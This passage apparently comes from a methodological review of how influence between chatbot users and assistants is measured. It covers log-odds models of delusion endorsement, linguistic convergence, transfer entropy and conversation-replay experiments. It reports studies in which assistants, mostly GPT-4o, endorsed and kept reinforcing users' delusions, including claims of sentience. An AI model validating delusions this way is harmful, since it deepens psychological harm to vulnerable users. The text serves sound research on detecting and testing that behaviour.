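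We can roughly estimate this indirect effect. If the beekeeper's message raises the chance of a delusional reply from 10% to 28%, it produces 0.18 extra delusional replies on average. Each of those adds a total of 4.0 log-odds to later replies, so the indirect effect is 0.18 × 4.0 = 0.7. The direct effect that remains after the first reply is only 1.6 − 1.25 = 0.35. A user's message can therefore affect replies for much longer than the half-life of 0.46 suggests. A company that wants to stop the process may care most about the assistant's self-influence, but anyone asking who started it also needs to count the indirect effect.

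### Influence over whole conversations

How much influence each path had in practice depends on both the effect of a single message and how often the source wrote something delusional. Mehta and colleagues therefore calculated each path's realised influence, β·z, at every message in the logs. This is the amount the path added to the log-odds of that message being delusional, according to the model.

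| Path | Half-life (turns) | Average influence | 95% interval | Messages above 0.5 | Messages above 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User → assistant | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.11 to 0.48 | 12.5% | 3.2% |
| Assistant → user | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.21 to 0.48 | 30.3% | 0.8% |
| User → user | 2.40 | 0.39 | 0.24 to 0.63 | 28.3% | 2.8% |
| Assistant → assistant | 2.52 | 1.09 | 0.77 to 1.40 | 47.1% | 25.8% |

The assistant's self-influence is the only path whose interval doesn't overlap with the others'. For about a quarter of the assistants' messages, this influence multiplied the odds of endorsing a delusion by more than seven. Mehta and colleagues compare the assistant to a flywheel that keeps turning after the user sets it in motion.

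The order of the two cross-influence paths has changed. A delusional message from the user has a larger total effect than one from the assistant (1.6 against 0.9), yet the assistant's average influence on the user is higher (0.38 against 0.24). The reason is that assistants wrote delusional messages more often (29.4% of their messages, against 15.5% of users'). If the speakers take turns, average influence should be roughly the total effect of a delusional message multiplied by how often the source writes one:

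- Assistant → user: 0.92 × 0.294 = 0.27
- User → assistant: 1.61 × 0.155 = 0.25

The assistant's higher rate slightly more than makes up for its weaker messages. These figures don't match the published averages exactly because they ignore differences between users in slopes and message counts. The published intervals for the two paths overlap almost completely, so the study doesn't establish which party influenced the other more on average.

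The user's influence was more uneven than the assistant's. It was above 0.5 for fewer messages but above 2.0 for more. With average slopes and alternating turns, the user's influence could not exceed 1.6 even if every user message were delusional. The peaks above 2.0 must therefore come from logs with steeper slopes or from users who sent several delusional messages before the assistant replied.

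Mehta and colleagues measured how long influence stayed high by correlating each path's influence at one message with its influence up to 20 messages later, counting only the target's messages. They used only conversations in which at least one speaker had endorsed a delusion three or more times. The correlation for the assistant's self-influence remained distinguishable from zero for 17 messages, compared with 10 for the user's. It remained so for 9 messages for the assistant's influence on the user and 4 for the user's influence on the assistant.

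These spans are much longer than the half-lives because delusional messages come in clusters. The effect of one delusional reply on the user is nearly gone after three messages, but by then the assistant has often written another. The assistant's influence on the user thus lasts in large part because the assistant kept endorsing delusions.

### A comparison with earthquakes

Statisticians who study earthquakes have a similar model. In a self-exciting point process, which Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971, each event temporarily raises the rate of further events, as an earthquake raises the rate of aftershocks:

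rate at time t = μ + Σ a·e^(−δ(t − t_i))

Here μ is the background rate, the sum runs over all earlier events at times t_i, a is the jump in the rate after each event, and δ is how fast that jump fades. Versions with two kinds of event let each kind raise the rate of the other, much as users and assistants influence each other in the delusion model. The models differ mainly in that a point process normally runs on clock time and adds to a rate, while Mehta and colleagues' model runs on turns and adds to log-odds. Log-odds also suit a conversation because no amount of influence can push the chance of a delusional message above 100%.

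A useful quantity in these processes is the average number of further events that one event directly causes, which is a/δ. If it is below 1, a burst of aftershocks dies out. The delusion model has no single equivalent, because the same rise in log-odds changes the chance by different amounts at different baselines. For small changes, the chance rises by about p(1 − p) times the rise in log-odds. With the average rates of 29.4% and 15.5%, one delusional message directly causes roughly

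- 4.0 × 0.21 = 0.84 further ones by the assistant, if the assistant wrote it
- 0.92 × 0.13 = 0.12 by the user, if the assistant wrote it
- 1.6 × 0.21 = 0.33 by the assistant, if the user wrote it

The shortest loop, from the assistant to the user and back, produces 0.12 × 0.33 = 0.04 delusional replies, compared with 0.84 through the assistant's self-influence. In a conversation where both speakers endorse delusions half the time, the figures would be about 0.09 and 1.0. The user's self-influence would make the loop somewhat stronger. Even so, these estimates suggest that the mutual influence in the paper's title did much less to keep delusions going than the assistant's self-influence, provided that the model has identified that self-influence correctly.

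### The test against a one-way model

Mehta and colleagues also fitted a version of the model without any influence of the assistant on the user. In this version, users' delusional messages depend only on their own baseline and their own earlier messages. A likelihood-ratio test compares how well two such models fit:

LR = 2 × (log-likelihood of full model − log-likelihood of reduced model)

The result was 2988.49 with 3 degrees of freedom, one each for the average slope, its spread between users and the decay rate. A value above 16.3 would already be significant at the 0.1% level. (The textbook threshold isn't exact here, because a decay rate has no meaning once the influence is zero, but the result is far too large for this to matter.)

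Users' delusional messages are therefore more predictable if we know what the assistant wrote before them. Much of the test statistic's size comes from the large sample, though. Users wrote roughly 200,000 of the messages, so the log-likelihood improves by about 1494 / 200,000 = 0.007 per message. On average, the full model gives a user message's label a probability less than 1% higher than the reduced model does. This average includes many messages with nothing delusional near them, and the improvement may be much larger in some stretches of conversation.

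The test also compares only two models. The reduced model cannot represent a topic that both speakers are discussing, so it would fit badly even if assistants had no influence but their messages revealed the topic. Like the Granger test it resembles, the comparison is about prediction.

### Topics that last

A topic that lasts through a conversation could produce much of the apparent influence. Suppose no message influences any other, and half of a user's conversations are about a time machine and half are about recipes. Each of the assistant's messages has a 60% chance of endorsing a delusion in the time machine conversations and no chance in the recipe conversations.

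After a delusional reply, the conversation must be about the time machine, so the next reply has a 60% chance of being delusional. If the conversations are equally long, then out of every 200 replies, 100 are about recipes, 60 are delusional replies about the time machine, and 40 are non-delusional replies about it. So 40 of the 140 non-delusional replies are about the time machine, and the chance that a non-delusional reply is followed by a delusional one is 0.6 × 40/140 = 17%. The gap between 60% and 17% is 2.0 in log-odds, about twice the 0.95 that the published estimates give for one delusional reply's effect on the next.

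The false influence would also appear to last, because a delusional reply from ten messages ago is as good a sign as a recent one that the conversation is about the time machine. A delusional message from the user is also a sign of the topic, so false influence would appear between speakers too. But an assistant's own earlier replies will often be the best guide to how it treats the current topic, so this problem may inflate the assistant's self-influence most.

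Separate intercepts for each user don't solve the problem, because the user in this example has both kinds of conversation. The real logs are also varied. A single user had 984 of the 4,761 conversations. Moore and colleagues describe someone who began by asking for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character played by the chatbot.

Giving each conversation its own intercept would help, but the median conversation has only 14 messages, so many of the intercepts would be estimated imprecisely. The intercepts would also remove some of the assistant's real influence if its first few replies had set the direction of the conversation, and they would not account for changes of topic partway through. Researchers could account for those changes by labeling the topic of each message and adding it to the equations, but this would hide the assistant's influence if the assistant had introduced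 the topic.

### Assistants that change

Differences between versions of an assistant could also be mistaken for self-influence. Moore and colleagues report that 81.0% of the chats were with GPT-4o and 11.8% with GPT-5. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared the two in ChatGPT's own interface and found that GPT-5 reinforced delusions less. If someone used both, delusional replies would tend to follow one another in their log partly because GPT-4o wrote most of them.

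Model versions differ even when they receive the same conversation. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, took excerpts from 18 of these users' logs and had newer and older systems write the assistant's next message. On excerpts chosen because the original assistant endorsed a delusion, GPT-4o endorsed one in 36.7% of its replies and GPT-5.4 in 1.2%, although both received the same delusional assistant messages. The half-life of 2.52 turns and the slope of 1.25 therefore describe the assistants in these logs, mostly GPT-4o, and may be far too high for a system like GPT-5.4.

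The same study casts doubt on the assumption that influence fades at a constant rate. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 more of the conversation before each excerpt, its rate of delusional behaviours (which include claims to be sentient) rose by about four percentage points for every 100 extra messages. They controlled for how many of the earlier assistant messages showed the same behaviour.

According to the estimates in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, messages that far back should have almost no direct effect. A hundred messages contain about 50 from the assistant, and after 50 turns only e^(−0.27 × 50), or about a millionth, of the assistant's influence on itself is left. GPT-5.4 may respond to long histories differently from GPT-4o. Fitting a model with two decay rates, one fast and one slow, could show whether some influence lasts much longer than the rest. The effect may also come from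 parts of the conversation that the labels leave out, such as an affectionate tone or a long role-play.

### What the labels add

The rater's errors, which the model ignores, could affect the short-term and long-term estimates in different ways.

When the rater scored an assistant's reply, the three earlier messages it saw were normally the user's last two and the assistant's previous one. Label leakage from the user's messages would therefore look like a strong influence of the user on the assistant that disappears after a turn or two, which is the pattern the study found. But leakage can't explain why the assistant's influence on itself lasts, because the rater didn't see the assistant's messages from two or more turns back.

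Random labeling errors can make the estimated half-life of self-influence too long. If every label were correct, the label on the assistant's previous message might contain nearly all the useful information about its next one. When that label may be wrong, older labels help establish whether the assistant was really endorsing a delusion, so the model gives them more weight.

The definition of a delusional message also adds some persistence. Under Moore and colleagues' codebook, raters include references to earlier delusional beliefs, so an assistant message that says "as we discussed, the bees know your name" gets the same label as one that introduces a new delusion. This makes sense for measuring whether a delusion is still part of the conversation, but anything that prolongs an old subject will also count as continued endorsement.

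Mehta and colleagues also point out that they modelled only endorsements, leaving the effects of refusals and corrections to later work. A reply that disputes the delusion therefore has an impulse of zero, as does a reply about the weather. Suppose the assistant tells the beekeeper that bees can't speak, and the beekeeper then defends the idea more angrily. The assistant may have provoked this, but the model can only attribute it to the beekeeper's baseline, the beekeeper's earlier messages or delusional replies from further back.

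### Beliefs that outlast a conversation

Resetting influence to zero at the start of each conversation does not affect five of the 19 logs, because each contains only one conversation. The others contain between 50 and 984 conversations, and some cover more than two years. If an assistant convinces a user that the bees can speak, and the user expresses that belief in the first message of the next conversation, the model can attribute it only to the user's baseline, so it will underestimate the assistant's influence.

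Some users also carried the assistant's influence into new conversations. Moore and colleagues describe one who asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the text into several new conversations. If the rater marks the pasted text as delusional, the model will attribute its effect on the assistant to the user. But an assistant wrote the text, so this is closer to the assistant influencing itself through the user. ChatGPT's stored memory could have a similar effect without the user doing anything.

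In the model, influence fades with each turn, however much time passes between turns, so a reply from ten minutes ago counts as much as one from last week if each was one turn back. A self-exciting point process would handle such gaps better and could also describe when users write, but it needs timestamps, which some of the logs lack.

### Users who came to harm

The 19 users or their families reported psychological harm, and Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. This selection could exaggerate the assistant's influence on users. If assistants endorsed a strange idea in conversations with 1,000 people and only 20 came to believe it, a study of just those 20 would suggest that users readily adopt what the assistant endorses, even though 98% of people didn't.

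Mehta and colleagues accept that their findings depend on this sample and don't apply to all chatbot users. They add that even a very small proportion of chatbot users could be hundreds of thousands of people. That is a good reason to study severe cases, and a model of how delusions develop in such cases doesn't need a representative sample. But the model can't show how likely a delusional reply is to affect someone who hasn't had a delusional episode.

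Their main practical recommendation is to test whether assistants can recover after writing something harmful, as well as whether they avoid writing it. Such tests would be useful even if much of the apparent self-influence comes from the conversation staying on the same topic, because an assistant that can't change course is a problem either way. Researchers can test whether the assistant's own words keep it from changing course by rewriting its earlier delusional replies, leaving the user's messages as they were, and checking whether the next reply changes.

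## Measuring influence in the wording itself

Every estimate in Mehta and colleagues' model depends on a rater's judgment about which messages endorse a delusion. Measures of wording don't require that judgment, because a program can check whether a message contains the word "not" without determining what the writer believes. The result for one speaker's message also never depends on what the other speaker wrote, which rules out label leakage.

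### Convergence

In an experiment by Levelt and Kelter, callers asked shopkeepers, "At what time does your shop close?" The shopkeepers were more likely to answer "At five o'clock" than "Five o'clock". Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee (2011), in *Chameleons in imagined conversations*, cite this as an example of convergence, a speaker's tendency to use a feature of language more often just after the other speaker has used it. They measure it as

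convergence = P(reply has the feature | previous message has it) − P(reply has the feature)

The second term is how often the replying speaker uses the feature anyway. A negative score means the speaker tends to avoid what the other has just used. The features were nine classes of function words, such as articles, prepositions, pronouns and negations, which people mostly choose without noticing.

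Suppose that the beekeeper and the assistant have 100 exchanges, and we count negations such as "not" and "never" (the numbers are invented):

| | Reply has a negation | Reply has none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beekeeper's message has a negation | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Beekeeper's message has none | 22 | 38 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The assistant's convergence toward the beekeeper is 28/40 − 50/100 = 0.20. Measuring the beekeeper's convergence toward the assistant requires a second count, which pairs each assistant message with the beekeeper's next one. Suppose 50 assistant messages contained a negation, and the beekeeper's next message also contained one in 23 of those cases. If the beekeeper used a negation in 40% of messages overall, the score is 23/50 − 0.40 = 0.06.

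The score can be positive even when the speakers are fictional. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee applied the formula to 220,579 exchanges from film scripts, where scriptwriters wrote both sides of each conversation, and found convergence for all nine classes of words.

### ChatGPT and its users

In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) applied the same formula to WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share. The sample contained up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages, with two to ten exchanges per conversation. Besides function words, Blevins scored the 100 most common nouns in each language, keeping only nouns with a synonym where possible, so that each one reflected a choice. For comparison, Blevins used two collections of English conversations between people, one of everyday dialogues and one of technical support chats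 about the operating system Ubuntu.

| Who converged toward whom (English) | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT toward users | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| Users toward ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People in everyday dialogues | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People asking for Ubuntu support | 0.022 | 0.104 |
| People giving Ubuntu support | 0.020 | 0.103 |

By this measure, ChatGPT converged about twice as strongly as its users on function words and three times as strongly on nouns. Users converged toward ChatGPT about as much as people converge toward each other. ChatGPT's average was higher than its users' in all eight languages. Its scores for function words ranged from 0.048 in Portuguese to 0.135 in Italian, while users' scores ranged from 0.016 in Chinese to 0.052 in Italian. Among the English function words, the gap was widest for negations (0.213 against 0.081) and narrowest for prepositions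 (0.022 against 0.018).

The finding about assistants also fits *Do language models accommodate their users?*, in which Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth saw strong convergence when they replaced turns in human dialogues with ones written by language models.

### Base rates, length and topic

The formula can give two speakers different scores even when neither influences the other. Suppose that some topics lead both parties to use words like "many" and "some". In 1,000 invented exchanges, the user writes such a word in 300 messages and the assistant in 600. Both do so in 200 exchanges, slightly more than the 180 we would expect by chance, and the overlap is the same whichever speaker writes first. The scores are then

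- assistant toward user: 200/300 − 600/1,000 = 0.067
- user toward assistant: 200/600 − 300/1,000 = 0.033

These are almost exactly the English averages for function words in WildChat. The assistant scores twice as high here only because it uses the words twice as often.

*A robust framework for estimating linguistic alignment in Twitter conversations* (Doyle, Yurovsky and Frank, 2016) avoids this problem by working in log-odds. It compares the odds that a reply has the feature when the preceding message has it with the odds when the preceding message doesn't. In the invented example, the first odds are 1.5 times the second in both directions, so each speaker scores ln 1.5 = 0.41. Blevins used the difference in probabilities, so unequal base rates may account for part of the gap between ChatGPT and its users.

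The base rates probably do differ, because assistants write longer messages. In a later WildChat sample, the median user message had 18 tokens (words or parts of words) and the median assistant message had 271. Length also complicates the comparison with human pairs, because Blevins's English ChatGPT conversations contain about 430 tokens per exchange, compared with about 28 in the everyday dialogues and 40 in the Ubuntu chats. The similar scores of 0.035 and 0.036 therefore don't rule out a real difference between how people respond to ChatGPT and how they respond to each other.

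Message length alone can also produce apparent convergence. If long messages tend to get long replies, and long messages contain more of every kind of word, the two speakers' word counts will be correlated. In *Not that much power*, Xu, Cole and Reitter (2018) re-examined the common finding that people match the language of powerful partners more closely, and found that the effect vanished or reversed once they controlled for simple features such as utterance length. Blevins reports no comparable control.

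Two speakers discussing the same topic will share words, especially nouns, even if neither influences the other. If a user asks why their code gives an error, almost any competent reply will contain "code" and "error". To test whether topic explained the convergence in film scripts, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee compared each line with the other character's second reply, which was probably still on the same subject. Convergence was lower than in the immediate reply for every class of words, so topic couldn't explain all of it. The same test on WildChat would show how much of ChatGPT's convergence of 0.442 for nouns remains when the immediate reply is compared with a later one.

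The formula can also count a user's own habits as the assistant's influence. Suppose the beekeeper is gloomy for a while and writes several messages full of negations. The assistant starts using negations too, and the beekeeper keeps using them. The formula counts this as the beekeeper converging toward the assistant, because it subtracts only the beekeeper's average rate and doesn't account for the beekeeper's previous message. The more readily an assistant copies its users, the more this error inflates the users' scores.

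### Whether convergence builds up

Blevins also tested whether convergence changes over a conversation by fitting a line to the scores at each turn, for each speaker and each kind of word in eight languages. Ten of the 32 lines had a significant slope, some upward and others downward. For English function words, both speakers' scores changed by less than 0.001 per turn.

Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, found that users do grow more like their assistants. They studied 1,319 longer English conversations from WildChat, all with GPT-4o. For each message they calculated the rates of ten classes of words, then compared those rates with the other speaker's preceding message. They also compared each message with one that the other type of speaker had written in a randomly chosen conversation. Their model is

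similarity = β0 + β1·real + β2·turn + β3·(real × turn)

where "real" is 1 for a real pair of messages and 0 for a random pair. The coefficient β1 is the average extra similarity of real pairs, and β3 is how much that extra similarity changes with each turn.

The extra similarity averaged 0.068 for assistants' messages and 0.037 for users'. (These figures resemble Blevins's convergence scores only by coincidence, because the scales differ.) The assistant adapted immediately, with an extra similarity of 0.171 in its first reply, then settled at a lower level. Users' extra similarity grew by 0.004 per turn, or 0.036 over nine turns. Of the ten classes of words, only the "I" and "you" pronouns contributed significantly to this growth. Similarity rose in only 50.2% of conversations.

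Both studies can be right, because a constant rate of convergence can still bring speakers closer. Suppose each message closes 10% of the remaining distance between the user's style and the assistant's. After ten messages, only about 35% of the original distance is left (0.9¹⁰). Blevins makes the same point about the two sets of results, but it holds only if users keep their adjustments. A user who repeats the assistant's wording once and then returns to their usual style can have a steady convergence score without becoming more like the assistant.

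In *Communication Accommodation Between Large Language Models and Users Across Cultures (Student Abstract)*, Chang and Wang also report that users and assistants become more alike over a conversation. Chen and colleagues point out that this earlier work had no random pairs for comparison.

Random pairs don't fully remove the effect of topic, because they come from conversations about other things. If a chat gradually turns into a role-play between a queen and her adviser, both speakers may start to use "I" and "you" in ways that suit the scene. Their messages would then become more similar to each other than to random messages, even if only the scene caused the change. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found no growth in conversations about coding and the strongest growth, 0.008 per turn, in a mixed group that included role-play, casual chat and translation. They conclude that an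 experiment would have to change the assistant's style partway through a conversation to confirm that users were adapting to it.

All of these WildChat results come from old assistants (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o). Newer assistants may well differ in how closely they match a user's wording, since GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 treated the same delusional conversations very differently in *DelusionEval*.

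### Semantic transfer entropy

Cross-lagged models deal with a speaker's habits by controlling for that speaker's earlier scores. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, do something similar with whole messages instead of scores. Their measure, semantic transfer entropy (STE), is how much better a language model predicts a speaker's next message when it can see the other speaker's earlier messages as well as the speaker's own. The assistant's influence on the user is

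STE(assistant → user) = E[log₂ P(user's message | user's past, assistant's past) − log₂ P(user's message | user's past)]

Goodall and colleagues divide the result by the number of tokens in the message to get bits per token. A score of one bit means that seeing the other speaker's messages doubles the probability of a typical token.

For example, suppose the assistant asks which hive hums loudest and the beekeeper answers, "The blue one." If the language model gives each token of the answer a probability of 1/8 when the question is in its context and 1/32 when it isn't, the score is −3 − (−5) = 2 bits per token.

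Language models predict each token by drawing on earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. To get the second probability, Goodall and colleagues mask the other speaker's recent messages, which blocks the language model from attending to them when it predicts the next message. Deleting those messages instead would shift the position of everything after them and change how the language model represents later replies. Masking still lets some information through, because the language model can attend to the beekeeper's earlier messages, which it processed with access to the assistant's messages. The score may therefore understate the assistant's total influence.

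Goodall and colleagues tested the measure on 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity. The score was 1.70 bits per token from persuader to listener and 0.05 in the other direction. This means the persuaders' messages made a typical token in the listeners' replies about 3.2 times as probable, while the listeners' messages made a typical token in the persuaders' replies about 4% more probable. The score was higher from persuader to listener in 98% of the conversations.

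However, a higher score did not make a donation more likely, and scores were lower in conversations where the persuader told a personal story. This makes sense because the score measures how predictable the wording is. "Have you heard of this charity?" makes the next few words easy to guess but doesn't change anyone's mind. A moving story might lead to a donation without affecting how the listener phrases the reply.

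The measure was also applied to 133 sessions of motivational interviewing, a style of therapy in which the therapist tries to draw out the client's own reasons for change. The score from therapist to client averaged 1.62 in the 23 sessions that experts classed as low quality and 0.76 in the 110 they classed as high quality. Goodall and colleagues suggest that weaker therapists steer the conversation, while better ones follow the client's lead. So a low score for an assistant wouldn't necessarily mean the conversation had little effect on the user.

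To interpret STE as causal influence, researchers need three assumptions, which Goodall and colleagues share with Granger causality:

- Stationarity: the relationship between the speakers' messages stays the same throughout. A conversation that moves from a hobby to a delusion may violate this.
- No hidden confounders: nothing unrecorded drives both speakers' language. The newspaper article about animals that sense storms would be one such confounder.
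- Correct model specification: the language model's probabilities capture the relevant dependence between messages. The main analyses used a fairly small language model, LLaMA 3.2-3B, although the main patterns also appeared with two others.

None of the tests used real conversations between people and assistants. Goodall and colleagues used the two sets of human conversations and dialogues in which GPT-5-nano wrote both sides, and tested a related measure on student essays. Real chats would add another problem, because an assistant's writing may be easier for a language model to predict than a person's. Suppose the assistant's messages take 1.5 bits per token to predict without the user's messages, and the user's take 5 bits without the assistant's. The user's influence could then score at most 1.5, while the assistant's could score up to 5. This problem was less likely in the persuasion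 test, where the two speakers' messages were about equally hard to predict given the full conversation.

### Emotion in co-written stories

In *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing*, Fundal and Bizzoni (2026) had 87 participants each take turns writing a story with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 or Qwen2.5. Every story had ten exchanges. The task largely removed differences in length, with turns averaging 26 words for people and 29 for assistants.

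To score emotion, Fundal and Bizzoni converted text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning. They subtracted the average embedding of some negative words from the average embedding of some positive words to get a direction from negative to positive. They then measured how far along that direction each turn lay. This method needs no raters, but the choice of positive and negative words affects the scores.

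The assistant's emotion moved in the same direction as the user's on 58.9% of turns, while the user's moved in the same direction as the assistant's on 49.2%. If the two moved independently and were equally likely to go up or down, we would expect 50%. The assistant could still be influencing users even though their figure is close to 50%, because if a move is the change from a speaker's own previous turn, an assistant that copies the user will lower the user's figure. After an unusually cheerful turn by the user, the assistant's emotion tends to rise, while the user's next turn tends to fall back toward their usual level, so the user appears to move against the assistant.

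Comparing the scores themselves avoids this problem. When the user's turn was one point more positive, the assistant's next turn was 0.232 points more positive. In the other direction, from assistant to user, the increase was 0.091 points. So users may have followed the assistant slightly, although some of the 0.091 could again come from the user's own earlier mood, which the assistant had matched.

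The study also used a language model to measure how much each turn helped to predict the next. Seeing the user's turn made the assistant's reply easier to predict by 1.03 bits per token, while seeing the assistant's turn made the user's reply easier to predict by 0.68 bits. Fundal and Bizzoni conclude that people drive the story and assistants mostly elaborate on it. They support this with a measure called resonance, which rises almost one for one with how novel a turn is (slopes of 0.941 for users and 0.837 for assistants). Much of that relationship is arithmetic, because resonance is novelty minus another score, so the slope would be exactly 1 even if novelty made no difference to the next turn.

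Users also wrote the first turn of each story, which gave them an early chance to set its direction. Without pairs of human writers for comparison, we can't tell whether a second human author would have followed the first just as closely.

### Matching words and changing beliefs

People in an argument often need the same nouns and negations, so their wording may converge while their views stay apart. A beekeeper who writes "This is not a discovery" has repeated the assistant's word while rejecting its claim. In a pilot with 24 couples from romantic comedies, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee found more convergence on articles among couples who quarrelled, though the sample was too small for statistical significance. A user can also change their mind without adopting any of the assistant's style, as when they answer a long argument with "ok, you've convinced me".

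*Characterizing the spiral*, a review of possible mechanisms behind AI-associated delusions, treats the matching of words and grammar separately from the development of a shared understanding. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles* (2026) found that one can happen without the other. In 148,484 conversations with AI from mainland China and Hong Kong, meaning converged in about 77% of cases, while wording diverged in about 57%. Convergence in meaning doesn't imply agreement, since two speakers may come to write about the same things and still disagree about them.

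## Replaying and editing conversations to find what moves the assistant

The methods described so far analyze conversations as they happened, so the effect of a shared topic can always be mistaken for influence. When measuring influence on the assistant, researchers can avoid this problem by changing one part of a saved conversation, as with the beekeeper's reworded message, and generating many replies to each version.

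*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) tests how a single user message affects the assistant's next reply. The researchers rewrote one message that a person had sent to an AI coach, kept the history, task and assistant fixed, and checked whether the next reply contained a particular conversational act. Each rewritten message is paired with its original, and only pairs with different outcomes carry information about the effect. Suppose, for illustration, that in 100 pairs the act appears only after the original message 30 times, only after the rewritten one 10 times, and after both or neither 60 times. McNemar's test gives the probability that 40 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 10, which is about 0.2%. In the actual study, the rewrites shifted the assistant's next act in the predicted direction for four assistants from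 three companies.

### A two-by-two design

Rewriting the user's messages leaves the assistant's own earlier words in place. To separate the two influences, researchers can prepare a neutral version of each speaker's turns and try every combination. In the beekeeper's chat, the user's earlier messages either stay as they were or become plain notes about hives and weather. The assistant's earlier replies either stay or become brief acknowledgements. All four histories end with the same question, "Does the hum predict rain?", and the researcher counts how many of the next replies endorse the claim. The percentages here are invented:

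| | Neutral assistant turns | Actual assistant turns |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral user turns | 4% | 28% |
| Actual user turns | 20% | 60% |

The rise from 4% to 60% then has three parts:

- User: 20 − 4 = 16 percentage points
- Self-influence: 28 − 4 = 24 points
- Joint: 60 − 20 − 28 + 4 = 16 points

The joint part is the extra endorsement that appears only when the user's excitement and the assistant's praise are both in the history. But its size, and even its sign, depend on the scale. In log-odds, the scale of the model that Mehta and colleagues fitted to delusional chats, the same four percentages give

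| Part | Percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| User | 16 | 1.79 |
| Self-influence | 24 | 2.23 |
| Joint | 16 | −0.44 |
| Total | 56 | 3.58 |

The two histories together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects when measured in percentage points, but a smaller one when measured in log-odds. If the separate effects simply added, endorsement with both actual histories would be 44% on the first scale and 70% on the second, compared with the figure of 60%. Neither scale is the right one. Percentage points show how many more users would see an endorsement, while log-odds account for how little room a chance near 0% or 100% has to move. Readers can calculate both results if a study publishes all four percentages.

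It is also unclear how to attribute the joint part. Splitting it equally would give the user 24 points and the assistant 32, but that is only a convention. The assistant also wrote its actual turns in response to the user's actual turns. The self-influence part measures the effect of those replies once they were in the history, regardless of who prompted them.

Estimating the joint part precisely takes many replies, because it combines the errors of four percentages. With 100 replies to each history, its 95% interval would run from about 0 to 32 points, and with 1,000 replies, from about 11 to 21. More replies narrow the interval only for this one conversation, so a claim about conversations in general would require testing many of them.

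### Taking away the assistant's own words

Most published experiments cover only part of this table. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five AI systems tasks such as maths and programming problems, with a simulated user revealing each request piece by piece. They then replayed the user's messages but replaced every earlier assistant reply with "Acknowledged". Across 2,973 conversations, this raised the average score for the final answer from 0.550 to 0.577 out of 1, so the assistants' own words had done slight harm on balance. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that involved calling software functions but fell by 0.133 on programming, where a later answer may well build on earlier code.

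The edit also makes the history much shorter. To test whether this mattered, Li and colleagues took 264 of the conversations and repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. Scores rose by 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the short version, so the rise came from removing the content of the replies rather than from shortening them. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) also controls for length, but on the user's side. AI agents scored 0.469 when the user's requests kept changing and 0.734 in equally long conversations where the requests stayed the same. The second score was close to the 0.778 the agents got when they received everything in one message.

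Li and colleagues' comparison corresponds to the bottom row of the invented table, 60% against 20%. The 40-point difference includes both the self-influence part and the joint part. An experiment that neutralises only the user's turns compares 60% with 28%, and its 32-point difference also includes the joint part. Adding the two differences counts the joint part twice and gives 72 points, although the total rise was only 56.

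Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time and had the assistant rewrite its later replies, keeping the user's messages the same. In 63.7% of the 237 conversations they tested, all of which had gone badly, at least one replacement improved the final score. It made almost no difference how far back the replaced reply was (a correlation of −0.005). That fits poorly with the idea that influence fades steadily with each turn, though the result may not carry over from maths problems to delusional chats, which are very different.

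The 63.7% is probably too high as a measure of influence. The team chose these conversations because the final answer was poor, and tried about six replacements in each, so some answers would have improved in a rerun without any edit. When the team repeated 60 of the strongest edits twice more, only 43 gave the same kind of result all three times, even with the randomness setting at zero. A fair test would compare edited reruns with unedited reruns rather than with the original conversation.

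Results from real chats are similarly mixed. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, found that replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often left the next reply as good as before, or better. In one chat, a user asked for code that used one method of mapping data, then later asked for a different method. The assistant wrote correct code when its old reply was removed from the history, but when the reply was left in, it carried over a setting from the first method and introduced a bug. However, 36.4% of users' later messages made sense without any history, and an experiment on those messages would find little self-influence in any assistant.

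The assistant's commitments in its earlier reply also matter. In *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026), hiding those commitments helped specifically when the assistant had settled on a wrong answer.

In a replay, "self-influence" means the influence of whatever text fills the assistant's earlier turns, even if the assistant didn't write it. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) took five long role-play conversations and rewrote the character's lines to be better or worse, while keeping the user's turns and the plot. Four AI systems then continued each version. The better lines raised the average score of the continuations by about 0.21 on a five-point scale, and the worse ones lowered it by about 0.13.

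### How replays can mislead

An edited history may not make sense. If the beekeeper writes "Thanks, I'll contact the investors you suggested" but the assistant's previous turn has been replaced with "Acknowledged", the next reply may be cautious because the conversation is strange rather than because the praise is gone. A neutral reply that still mentions investors avoids this, but it leaves in some of what the experiment was meant to remove. Researchers can try two or three different neutral versions and check whether they give similar results.

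Researchers may also lack the system prompt and stored memory that the original assistant received. *DelusionEval*, which replays delusional chats, gives an idea of how far a replay can differ from the original. After scoring each new reply, Moore and colleagues went back to the real history, so new replies never affected later ones. In the original transcripts, 86.2% of the scored replies showed delusional behaviour. GPT-4o had written most of those replies, but when the team ran it on the same histories, the figure was 50.3%.

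Moore and colleagues suggest that the gap may be due to missing system prompts, missing memory and differences between versions of GPT-4o. Regression toward the mean would also contribute. Because they picked excerpts in which the original assistant behaved badly, even a perfect copy would behave better on average when rerun. The 60% in a two-by-two table should therefore come from rerunning the assistant on the actual history, not from the original transcript.

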